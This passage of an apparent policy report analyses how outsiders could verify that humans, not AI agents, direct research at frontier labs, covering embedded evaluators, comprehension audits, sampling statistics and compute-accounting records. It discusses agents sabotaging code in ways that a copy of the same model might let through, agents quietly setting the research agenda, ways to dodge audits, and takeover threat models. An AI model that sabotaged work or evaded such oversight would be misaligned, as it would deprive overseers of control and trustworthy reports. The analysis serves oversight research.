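Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The third adds employee-like access, and so far only METR has it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business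 owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Only the third tier seems to give enough access to test who directs the research, though the second might if it included staff interviews and approval records.

According to McCandlish, METR's November report on the research speedup is separate from this commitment, and the study began well before it. Readers can judge embedded evaluation once the six-person team publishes its work, and can then check whether that work covers how people approve research. Anthropic describes the team's job as risk assessment, which could cover human direction but doesn't have to.

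OpenAI has promised a similar approach, and ITPro reported in November that the company had signed a safety agreement with four firms. But OpenAI can choose which staff assessors speak to. In an audit of human direction, it could use that power to send assessors to its most careful managers and keep them away from the hurried ones. It is unclear from the terms reported so far whether any assessor will be as free as an employee to approach other staff with questions.

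### A check that depends on goodwill

The lab decides who comes in and what they can look at. In its study of the speedup, METR got most of the data it asked for, but Anthropic withheld some that it considered too sensitive. According to Globaia, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached conclusions on it. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but dividing computing power is one of the consequential decisions that people are supposed to make, and an auditor with a legal right to the records could have continued the check.

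Several labs can voluntarily cooperate with the same evaluator. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). This suggests that an evaluator could ask all four labs the same questions about human direction of their research and compare the answers. All four would have to agree, though, and the lab with the weakest supervision would have the most reason to refuse.

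Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the inspectors' authority, since a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the inspectors. With no such regulator for AI, thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least get the unredacted METR report to officials.

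Bank supervisors couldn't simply take over the job either. Bodkin and colleagues note that US guidance on how banks should manage model risk, revised in 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing.

### Whether six people are enough

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from the computer security industry. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but warned that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. In security audits of large organisations, he says, two auditors find real problems where they have time to look and miss the rest.

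Krell is right if the job is to find every problem. Checking a claim about human direction takes less work, because the claim concerns how a lab usually works and a small number of major decisions. If a lab did 20 large training runs in a quarter, six people could trace them all. They could check a random sample of the more routine approvals. If one approval in ten was nominal, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If only one in 200 was, the chance would fall to 14%. A small team can therefore catch a widespread habit of approving without reading, but will probably miss a rare lapse, even an important one.

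This works only if the auditors draw the sample themselves and can recognise a nominal approval. They need to know enough about training models to tell a good reason from one that only sounds plausible, and many people with that knowledge already work for the labs. METR can't simply move its six people from lab to lab, since much of their value comes from having spent months learning how one company works. If every company that signed the White House accord wanted a team of the same size, they would need 36 such people, and more if one team were to check another's work.

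### Keeping secrets without hiding the evidence

Labs have good reason to worry about the information an evaluator takes off their premises, since an evaluator that holds secrets from four labs is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

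Working on the lab's premises and equipment reduces this risk, but the lab may then be able to see which files its evaluators open. Staff might also hesitate to use the company's messaging system to tell an evaluator that nobody reads the agents' memos, so METR's request for private interviews matters here too.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that confidentiality also keeps people from developing safety standards, because it forces them to rely on opaque judgement. She considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, since companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra was writing for herself, but she works at METR, which makes the kind of judgements whose weight with the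 public she is questioning.

Her argument applies strongly to human direction, since nobody has agreed how many refusals or how much reading time would be enough, and two competent auditors could disagree about the same lab. Readers would learn nothing from that disagreement if each auditor published only a verdict. Publishing their counts, their sampling method and a few anonymised cases would let other people debate how much is enough and give the next auditors a baseline.

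### Findings that date within months

METR began its review of the February risk report on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered. The review of the August risk report came out on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. Anthropic had since finished training at least two more models. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks of progress was equivalent to about seven months before.

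The delay could become a bigger problem. Globaia cites writers at the publication Scheme who point out that METR's data fit a one-time jump in the pace of progress as well as they fit a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. In a loop, the findings of an audit that always took three months would be more out of date each year. METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during its 11 weeks at Anthropic.

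The way people supervise research can change overnight, even though it may change more slowly than the models do. If a manager decided to let agents start large training runs without approval, outsiders could no longer rely on the previous month's audit to judge whether humans direct the research. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for continuous assurance that responds to changes in risk. For human direction, the auditor could name in advance the changes that would void the result, such as wider permissions for agents, a new internal model that takes over research work, or a large cut in the time staff spend on review. The lab would have to report any of these within days, and the auditor would recheck the affected part without waiting for the next annual visit.

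## Examining whether staff understand the research they approve

An evaluator inside a lab might see from the logs that a manager spent forty minutes on an agent's memo before approving a training run. To find out whether the manager understood the memo, she would have to ask. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a formal way of asking, which they call a comprehension audit. The people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they can't, the lab pauses the research and any work that depends on it.

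Nuclear plant operators and pilots already have to show that they understand their work before they get a licence. But engineers understand reactors and aircraft far better than anyone understands why a large AI model behaves as it does, so a comprehension audit has to separate what staff should know from what nobody knows.

### Choosing the work and preparing without notice

Auditors examine one "contribution" at a time, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how the lab trains models. A contribution can include hundreds of code changes or the work of hundreds of agents running at once. Whoever directed it and accepted the result must answer for all of it, however much of the work AI did, so a team can't excuse a gap in its knowledge by saying that an agent handled that part.

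The auditors first spend about two weeks learning how the lab works, much as a new researcher would. They need the kind of access that embedded evaluators or AAL-2 auditors have. They then follow the lab's experiments, code changes and major approvals, and choose which contributions to examine within a fixed budget. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as transcripts in which staff have started giving agents vaguer instructions or spending less time reading their output.

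Next the auditors read the code, experiment designs, results and decision records without telling the team. They can use AI to navigate the material, but they must learn it well enough to run the meeting themselves. If the work looks low-risk or the team clearly understands it, the auditors can drop the audit and write a short report explaining why. They can't drop contributions they picked at random, because leaving out the easy cases would distort the audit results.

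The auditors wait until then to notify the team, and they schedule the meeting soon enough afterward that nobody has time to fill the gaps in their knowledge. The lab proposes who will attend, and the auditors can call in anyone else who did a material part of the work. If the meeting doesn't happen by the deadline, the lab has to pause the work until it does.

### The meeting

The meeting lasts about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Staff can use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. If an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, they have to say so.

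How much staff need to know depends on the subject. They must deeply understand the design, how the code behaves and the process, including why they made important changes. They must be familiar with the findings and the analysis of results, and show signs of having taken proper care with them. They don't have to explain what happens inside the model, or why it behaves as it does, beyond what the field as a whole knows. The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone can answer each important question. If the expert on an important system leaves, colleagues who keep building on it have about two months to learn it.

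Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the meeting with a fictional case that they asked Claude to draft and then edited themselves. In it, a five-person team has built software that tries many ways of fine-tuning a model, scores the results and automatically sends the best version to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. People reviewed every change, but the auditors noticed that the team's output had tripled while reviewers were leaving fewer comments per line.

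The team lead explains the overall design well. An auditor asks how the software scores a run that stops early, and he says it leaves the run out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore score higher than finished ones on tests it never completed. The auditor asks whether this has ever happened, and nobody knows. A fixed questionnaire would probably have missed the problem, because the lead's first answers were good.

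### Three grades and a pause

This team fails because it had a critical gap in its understanding of the code that decides which models other teams receive. One critical gap is enough to fail a team, even if, as here, its explanation of the design was sound. A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined, even with minor gaps. A team gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for fixing the problem, if the problem is in a less critical area or if the team lost the knowledge when someone left.

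The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. If it still disagrees, it can appeal to a review board, which might be part of a regulator, an accrediting body or the lab itself. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, since a second meeting would give the team more time to study. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

After a failed examination, the lab must stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use. An executive is responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline, and the lab can lift the pause once the auditors confirm that the team understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

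The weak point is enforcement, because the lab's own research leaders impose the pause and the auditors only monitor whether they do. Unless the law requires the pause, a chief executive with a rival's launch a week away could ignore it, and the auditors could do little more than report her.

### How many audits a lab would need

Auditors can examine only a small share of a lab's work, so they need to know how many audits would reveal a widespread problem. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail. The chance that one randomly chosen contribution passes is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability d, the auditors need the chance of seeing none to be no more than 1 − d:

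(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 1 − d

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − f), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of audits:

n ≥ ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

Suppose a quarter of the contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding one. Then n must be at least ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or −4.605 / −0.2877, which is 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, so they need 17. If only 5% would fail, the calculation is −4.605 / −0.0513, or 89.8, and they need 90. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures for other cases:

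| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors choose contributions at random and that failures are independent of each other. If all the failures were in one team and the auditors checked 17 contributions from other teams, they would find none. If they checked 17 contributions from a single team, they would mostly learn how that team works.

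The formula also assumes that a team that doesn't understand its work always fails the audit. If auditors recognised only half of these teams, a true rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and they would need 35 audits instead of 17.

A clean record is therefore easy to overrate. If 17 random audits found no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 16%. If the true rate were 5%, 17 audits would find no failures about 42% of the time. A lab that publishes the number of failures should also publish how many audits there were and how many of them the auditors chose at random.

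### Less comment on more code

Since labs keep their code private, Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining human attention in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They studied 2,135 projects by 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

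The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code by the end. In early 2024, human reviewers left about 4 comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes with no detectable AI use and 1.4 on changes with some. People reviewed 79% of the changes without detectable AI use, about the same share as before. But for 42 accounts that each got at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, the share of changes people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to a fifth in June 2026.

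The halved rate of comments per line may overstate how much less careful reviewers have become. In the study's monthly data, the average reviewed change without detectable AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell from roughly 1.5 to 1.1, so larger changes account for most of the decline. Reviewers might be skimming these changes, but the changes might also contain more repetitive or automatically generated lines that need little discussion.

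Even a clear decline in public code would be weak evidence about frontier labs. The study detected AI use in only 17% of changes by the second quarter of 2026, far below the share of AI-written code at Anthropic. The 17% is a minimum, since many tools leave no trace, but the two settings are still very different. Reviewers at a lab may also leave no written comment because they discussed the change in person, asked an agent to explain it, or understood it and had nothing to say.

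### Whether using AI reduces understanding

Experiments give better evidence, though about different people. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then all took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

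How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because they were more curious. But the two approaches would look almost the same in a count of AI-written code.

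Labs now mostly use agents rather than chatbots. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple web game, some with an agent that edited their code directly and the rest with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built better games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored higher than those who accepted them automatically (78% against 62%), though they also knew more about programming to begin with. Even the students who accepted edits file by file scored below the average for students who wrote the code themselves. If the same is true at labs, reviewing an agent's work may not give people the understanding they used to get from doing it.

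Using AI doesn't have to reduce understanding, but handing it the whole task probably does. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gains went mainly to people who had asked for explanations. The paper also cites trials with 1,222 participants in total in which AI help harmed later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

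None of these experiments followed experienced researchers over months of work on their own projects. Such researchers may be able to judge an agent's experiment well without writing any code, or their skills may slowly fade. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI wears down the abilities people need to oversee it. In a November survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do when they use AI. They also felt less control over its design, but reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. If skills do fade, auditors can't assume that a team that passed in January would still pass in December.

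### Cramming, blame and cost

Staff might cram for an audit or secretly use AI during it. To guard against this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and the auditors' power to fail a team they suspect of cheating. They don't say exactly how short the notice should be, and a good researcher could learn a small piece of work in a weekend. If she did, an outsider couldn't infer from a pass that she had understood the work when she approved it. The auditors should compare her answers with what she wrote at the time.

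The ban on AI also needs supervision. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, about 25% did. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens. Lab staff whose answers could delay a release would have a much stronger reason to cheat than those participants, who were working online for a flat fee.

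The lab might also blame a junior engineer for failing to understand a system that managers gave her no time to read. Under the proposal, the whole team shares responsibility, an executive has to fix the problem, and a failure can't affect anyone's performance review. These rules should help prevent formal punishment, but colleagues could remember whose wrong answer held up a launch, so staff may still see the audit as a threat.

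The audits themselves would take a modest amount of work. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or 1,000 hours in total. Lab staff would spend about 150 hours on it, not counting time to train the auditors and set up their access. At the same rate, 90 audits would take about 4,000 auditor hours, or two people working for a year. The pause after a failed audit is likely to be a much larger burden, since it could hold up a major model for weeks. A lab in a close race would be under pressure to insist on easier questions or friendlier auditors. Legal requirements that apply to all its rivals would reduce that pressure.

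Nobody has tried any of this at a frontier lab. A pilot would first have to show that the grading is reliable, and Bodkin and colleagues want two auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time. They acknowledge that if almost everyone passed, they couldn't tell whether the staff were well informed or the test was too easy. A pilot could check this by having a few teams secretly present work they had first seen a day earlier. If the auditors passed those teams too, the test would be too easy.

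### Whether AI could do the understanding instead

Some researchers would question the value of checking whether staff understand the research. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change and doesn't get tired. Anthropic's AI reviewer would have caught some of the bugs that its staff let through. If AI becomes better than people at finding mistakes, making staff study the code might slow the research without making it safer. Bodkin and colleagues cite a research agenda that aims to automate AI research without human inspection, and a startup, Recursive, that is pursuing AI self-improvement with automated checks. Both acknowledge that they haven't solved the safety problem.

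Bodkin and colleagues welcome AI review as an addition, but want to keep requiring human understanding until someone makes a strong case that AI review is safe enough by itself. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to drop that requirement. An opponent could reply that nobody has shown human understanding is enough either. A team could explain its design and most of its code correctly and still miss a few lines that an agent had added to sabotage the next model.

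A second model may well be better than a tired engineer at catching ordinary bugs. But if the model that wrote the code sabotaged it deliberately, a copy of that model might share its goals and let the sabotage through. A person wouldn't share those goals, but would have to know the code well enough to notice that something was wrong. So even if AI does most of the reviewing, a lab has good reason to keep people who understand at least the most critical parts of the code.

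Labs could also have AI explain its work to the people who approve it. This may help, but *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that people given more explanation than they can absorb may stop trying to understand and instead follow the AI's advice blindly. A comprehension audit would test whether the explanations worked, because staff would have to answer questions without the AI's help.

An outsider can check a lab's claim that people direct its research without settling whether AI review is safer than human review. If a lab decides that AI review is safer and tells its staff to stop reading the code and the experiments, it may be right about safety, but it can no longer cite their approvals as evidence that they direct the research.

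### What a pass proves

In another of Bodkin and colleagues' fictional cases, an engineer sees a strange result in a model evaluation, runs the test again and reports only the second result. She can list the possible causes, but she doesn't know which is correct and admits she can't justify leaving out the first result. She still passes because she understands what she did and can discuss its flaws. The audit measures understanding, and the auditors address poor scientific judgement through recommendations. This gives staff less reason to hide mistakes, but it also means that a pass doesn't guarantee that the research is sound.

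People can also understand research without having chosen its aims. Suppose the agents at Birch, the invented lab, come up with 200 ideas, discard 195 and run experiments on the other five. The staff study those five and can explain every design choice, so they pass the examination. If they had learned the agents' reasons, they would even do well on questions about why the work took that direction.

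To find out who set the direction, the auditors could also pick ten discarded ideas at random from the agents' logs and ask the research leads why the lab didn't pursue them. If the leads remember an idea and can explain why it was dropped, or can point to a rule they set that excluded it, they had some part in choosing the direction. If they have never heard of any of the ten and set no rule that excluded them, the agents are probably setting much of the research agenda, even if the staff understand the remaining experiments well.

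A failure is easier to interpret, because if nobody on the team can explain an important part of the work, nobody had informed control over it, regardless of who signed the approval. One failure proves this only for one piece of work, but several in a random sample would be strong evidence against a lab's claim that people direct its research.

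## What compute records can and cannot show

A training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, draws power and is billed to someone, so it leaves evidence that doesn't depend on what a manager remembers or is willing to admit to an auditor. Compute accounting means recording how much computing power a lab uses, who uses it and what for. It appeals to outsiders who want to check labs because chips are physical and expensive, their owners meter them closely, and a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. But most of these records concern the amount of computing, and very few show who decided to do it.

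### From the power supply to the lab's own books

Outsiders can estimate a lab's total computing power fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch then works out which Nvidia chips OpenAI probably added each year and how much power each type needs. The mix matters a lot because, by Epoch's figures, a gigawatt could run either about 690,000 H100s, analysts' standard unit, or about 480,000 of the newer GB200s, which together match the computing power of 1.2 million H100s. Epoch's central estimate for OpenAI is the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending ($16.3 billion in 2025) and the rental price of chips, gives the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s.

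Anthropic's computing capacity is harder to estimate. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts for the end of 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. It would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year.

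Both methods could miss computing power that a lab rented through another company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. A lab that wanted to train a model in secret would therefore have many possible suppliers, but it would still have to pay them.

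To learn about the research, an outsider needs to know how a lab divides its total compute. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, partly shows this. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and up to $640 million for free use of Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about $33 million a day, for training, research and internal use. These uses made up 66% of the computing bill, compared with about 50% a year earlier.

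The $5.93 billion covers both training runs that executives debated for a month and overnight experiments that an agent thought up by itself. Anthropic says all its work draws on one shared pool of computing power but, as Tom's Hardware notes, it hasn't explained how it divides the pool. The company also says customers want more computing than it has, so any chip it gives to internal agents could have earned revenue instead. Somebody at Anthropic presumably weighs that choice, but the prospectus gives only the resulting costs. OpenAI has filed for its own listing confidentially.

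Cloud providers hold a second set of records. They own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so an auditor could compare the providers' bills with a lab's own total and look for missing hours. But a bill for chip time doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or running agents. The providers also have their own interests, since Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Google DeepMind gets its computing power from its parent company, so an auditor there would have no independent supplier to ask.

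### Two measures that should rise with automation

Two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose use these records. One tracks how a lab divides its computing power between training, evaluation, experiments, customers and internal inference (running its own models for its own work). Agents that write code or analyse results use internal inference, so its share should grow as they take over work from people. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with customer use, because a growing company needs more of both. If both double, growth is enough to explain the rise, but if internal inference doubles while customer use stays the same, automation is a likelier explanation.

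Labs could produce these figures without much effort. They already track computing closely to control costs, and they reserve hardware for large training runs months ahead. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to label each job that staff or agents submit, with a separate classifier for agent and chat logs. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, since rivals could learn how much computing a lab has and how productively the lab uses it. In 2024, many labs stopped disclosing how much computing their main training runs used.

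Internal inference can also rise without agents doing more of the research. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever worked. Each attempt uses inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a plan for slowing AI development, counts these attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. Under that definition, a lab could double its internal inference just by running more reinforcement learning.

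The share can also fall while automation grows. Anthropic claims, according to Tom's Hardware, that its September model, Opus 5.5, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through better efficiency. If a new model let agents do the same work with 40% less computing, a lab could give them 50% more work and still use less internal inference than before.

The other metric is capital share:

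capital share = (computing costs for research ÷ all research spending) × 100

Suppose a lab spends $4 billion a year on research computing and $1 billion on staff, a capital share of 80%. If agents replaced half the staff and the lab spent the savings on running them, the share would rise to 90% ($4.5 billion out of $5 billion). It would also rise to 90% if the lab kept all its staff and spent another $5 billion on training ($9 billion out of $10 billion). Internal inference would rise in the first case and training in the second, which is why Chan and colleagues recommend reading the two metrics together.

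Higher chip prices and wasteful computing would also raise capital share. Hiring could hold it down, because people may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them. A lab might then hire more researchers in the same year that its agents took over most of the tasks researchers used to do.

### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic's two safety shares are a small part of such a breakdown. They cover the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Mint. Safety accounted for about 6% of all research computing. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that safety projects received about 12% of AI-driven computing, a figure that is easy to mistake for AI's share of all research computing.

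The two percentages do put a ceiling on AI's share, assuming that the AI-driven part belongs to the same total. Let a be the AI-driven share of research computing, and s the share of the remaining research computing that went to safety. Then:

0.12a + s(1 − a) = 0.06

Since s can't be negative, a can't exceed 50%, so AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's research computing that week, allowing for rounding. It may have used far less, because the published figures also fit an a of 40% with an s of 2%, or an a of 10% with an s of about 5.3%.

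Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it classified work as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. A project that was mostly about safety but also made the model somewhat better at coding could be safety work under Anthropic's rule and capabilities work under theirs. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety work might therefore be lower under their definition.

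The choice of week could matter even more. Suppose a lab's safety teams use 6 of its 100 units of computing every week, and the lab then starts a training run that adds another 100 units a week. The safety share falls to 3%, although the safety teams use as much computing as before. A lab that published only the figures from before the run would report twice that share. Anthropic may not have chosen its week to raise the share, but readers can't tell without seeing other weeks, and the company dropped METR's planned check of this split. Even a full year of figures would be a poor measure of how seriously Anthropic takes safety because safety research usually needs less computing than large training runs, as the company points out.

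The figures also do not show who set these priorities. Safety's larger share of AI-driven research could mean that staff deliberately gave agents safety problems, that such problems are easier to hand over, or that the agents picked them.

### One budget at two labs

Even a complete and honest breakdown of a lab's computing would not show whether humans still direct the research. Suppose that two invented labs, Alder and Birch, each spend $1 billion a month on computing and change how they divide it in the same way over a year. Internal inference here means only the computing used to run agents that help with research.

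| Use of computing power | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | 35% | 25% |
| Experiments | 25% | 15% |
| Internal inference | 5% | 30% |
| Serving customers | 30% | 25% |
| Idle | 5% | 5% |

Internal inference has grown sixfold. In January it was a sixth of the computing that customers used, and by December it was 1.2 times as much. This is a strong sign of automation, but capital share has barely changed. Spending on research computing (the first three rows) has risen from $650 million to $700 million a month. If research staff cost another $100 million a month throughout, capital share has gone from 86.7% to 87.5%.

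At Alder, researchers choose the questions and write down beforehand what result would change their minds. They send agents to run the experiments and reject much of what comes back. At Birch, agents read last week's results, propose the next experiments, run them and tell a manager which model to train, and she agrees. Agents at the two labs write the same amount of code and read the same number of results, so the labs' compute breakdowns match. Alder's careful supervision could even lead it to use more internal inference than Birch, since a researcher who doubts a result may ask for three more analyses.

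An outsider can't tell the two labs apart from the breakdown because making a decision takes so little computing. Suppose an agent uses 10 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to decide which of five models to train, and the training then takes 10 million. The decision used a millionth as much computing as the training. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, treat activities that need little computing as negligible. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to slow AI progress by limiting computing. But some of the activities this rule leaves out are the most important ones for an outsider checking who directs the research.

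### Recording who launched each run

An outsider can learn more from a breakdown if the lab also records who started each job. Dean and Larsen propose a database that would record this, although they designed it to check how much computing goes into capabilities. Each research entry would list the job's owner, code, datasets and GPU-hours. It would also identify the agent, if any, that started the job, and link to any other jobs and agents the job started. Entries for internal inference would link to the research jobs the agents launched.

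An auditor could use these links to trace a large training run back to a person and read what that person had asked for. At Alder, the links might lead through two agents to a researcher's detailed plan, while at Birch they might lead through nine agents to an instruction from last March to keep improving the model's coding scores. Both runs would have a human owner in the database, so the auditor could learn little from the owner's name alone.

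The auditor also needs the text of those instructions. Dean and Larsen's design would exempt a lab from logging transcripts of any model use with zero data retention, an arrangement in which nobody stores the model's inputs or outputs. Customers with confidential data may need that arrangement. But if a lab ran its own research agents the same way, an auditor could see which agent launched a run but not why. A check on human direction should therefore require the lab to keep its internal transcripts.

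The auditor next matches the log with the lab's approval records. Suppose the log lists 20 runs of more than a million GPU-hours in one quarter. Each should have a sign-off that predates the run and covers the computing it used. Fifteen do. Managers signed off two runs after they had started, two runs used more than twice the approved computing, and one has no sign-off. A quarter of the large runs therefore lacked proper approval, though the lab could have shown an outsider signed forms for 19 of the 20.

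A lab could avoid the threshold by splitting a run of 10 million GPU-hours into 20 jobs of 500,000. The auditor should add together jobs that contribute to the same model, and calculate how much of the lab's experimental computing the approved runs cover. If they cover 40%, agents may be choosing the experiments that use the other 60%, each too small to need approval. Those experiments could largely determine the next big run before any manager sees a proposal.

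Matching can show that a person approved a run in time, but not that she understood it. It can still help auditors choose whom to examine. They might start with the manager whose run had the longest chain of agents leading to it, or the one who approved six runs in an afternoon.

All of this depends on a complete log. Dean and Larsen think their basic design isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a lab the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025 could still misreport the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. They also warn that executives could lie or staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

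They want labs to publish a breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, through a channel with penalties for false reports. Labs could start by publishing it in the safety frameworks that California requires and later move it to financial disclosures, where misreporting carries real liability. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the lab had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random and weighted by the compute each used. An auditor could check human direction in the same way, by drawing 30 capabilities projects, tracing each to whoever proposed it, and publishing how many began with a person.

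### Caps on research and delays for new models

Several proposals would use compute records to enforce limits. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any rule to slow AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs verified reports of how labs use their computing. Otherwise a lab could break the rule on machines that auditors don't monitor. Auditors would have to confirm that the lab uses the computing they can see as it reported, and that it has no other computing.

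Lifland, who works with the AI Futures Project, favours capping the share of computing that goes to AI research, and gives 10% as an example. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself at a runaway pace) by a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should use the year to agree on something more durable. In early 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's computing went to training, research and internal use. A 15% cap might require cutting that share by about three-quarters, depending on how much of it counts as capabilities work.

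Labs under a cap would have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities research as exempt work. Westover and Sheffield accept that the boundary between the two is too fuzzy to sort every project correctly. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work escape the cap. They suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, the one for product development, or both if auditors couldn't apply them. That would make the rule easier to enforce, but it would give labs less reason to protect their safety research from cuts.

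A cap would also restrict research less as labs used computing more efficiently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who sees this efficiency as a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If labs learned to get the same results from half the computing, a 15% cap would allow as much research as a 30% cap had before.

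A delay rule would instead stop a lab from using a new model in its own research for a set period. This could have a large effect, since METR linked much of Anthropic's acceleration to three unreleased models. To verify a delay, auditors would have to confirm that no internal job ran the restricted model. According to Lifland, they would also need to distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs and account for all of the lab's computing. Otherwise, a lab might do its research through the service it sells to customers, or through a rival's, and bring the results back.

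Governments could also require approval before large training runs. Auditors could enforce this rule only if they knew that no runs were hidden. Lifland worries that researchers would keep improving their methods while they waited for approval. Those improvements could cause a sudden jump in capabilities once a run was approved, or be stolen before then.

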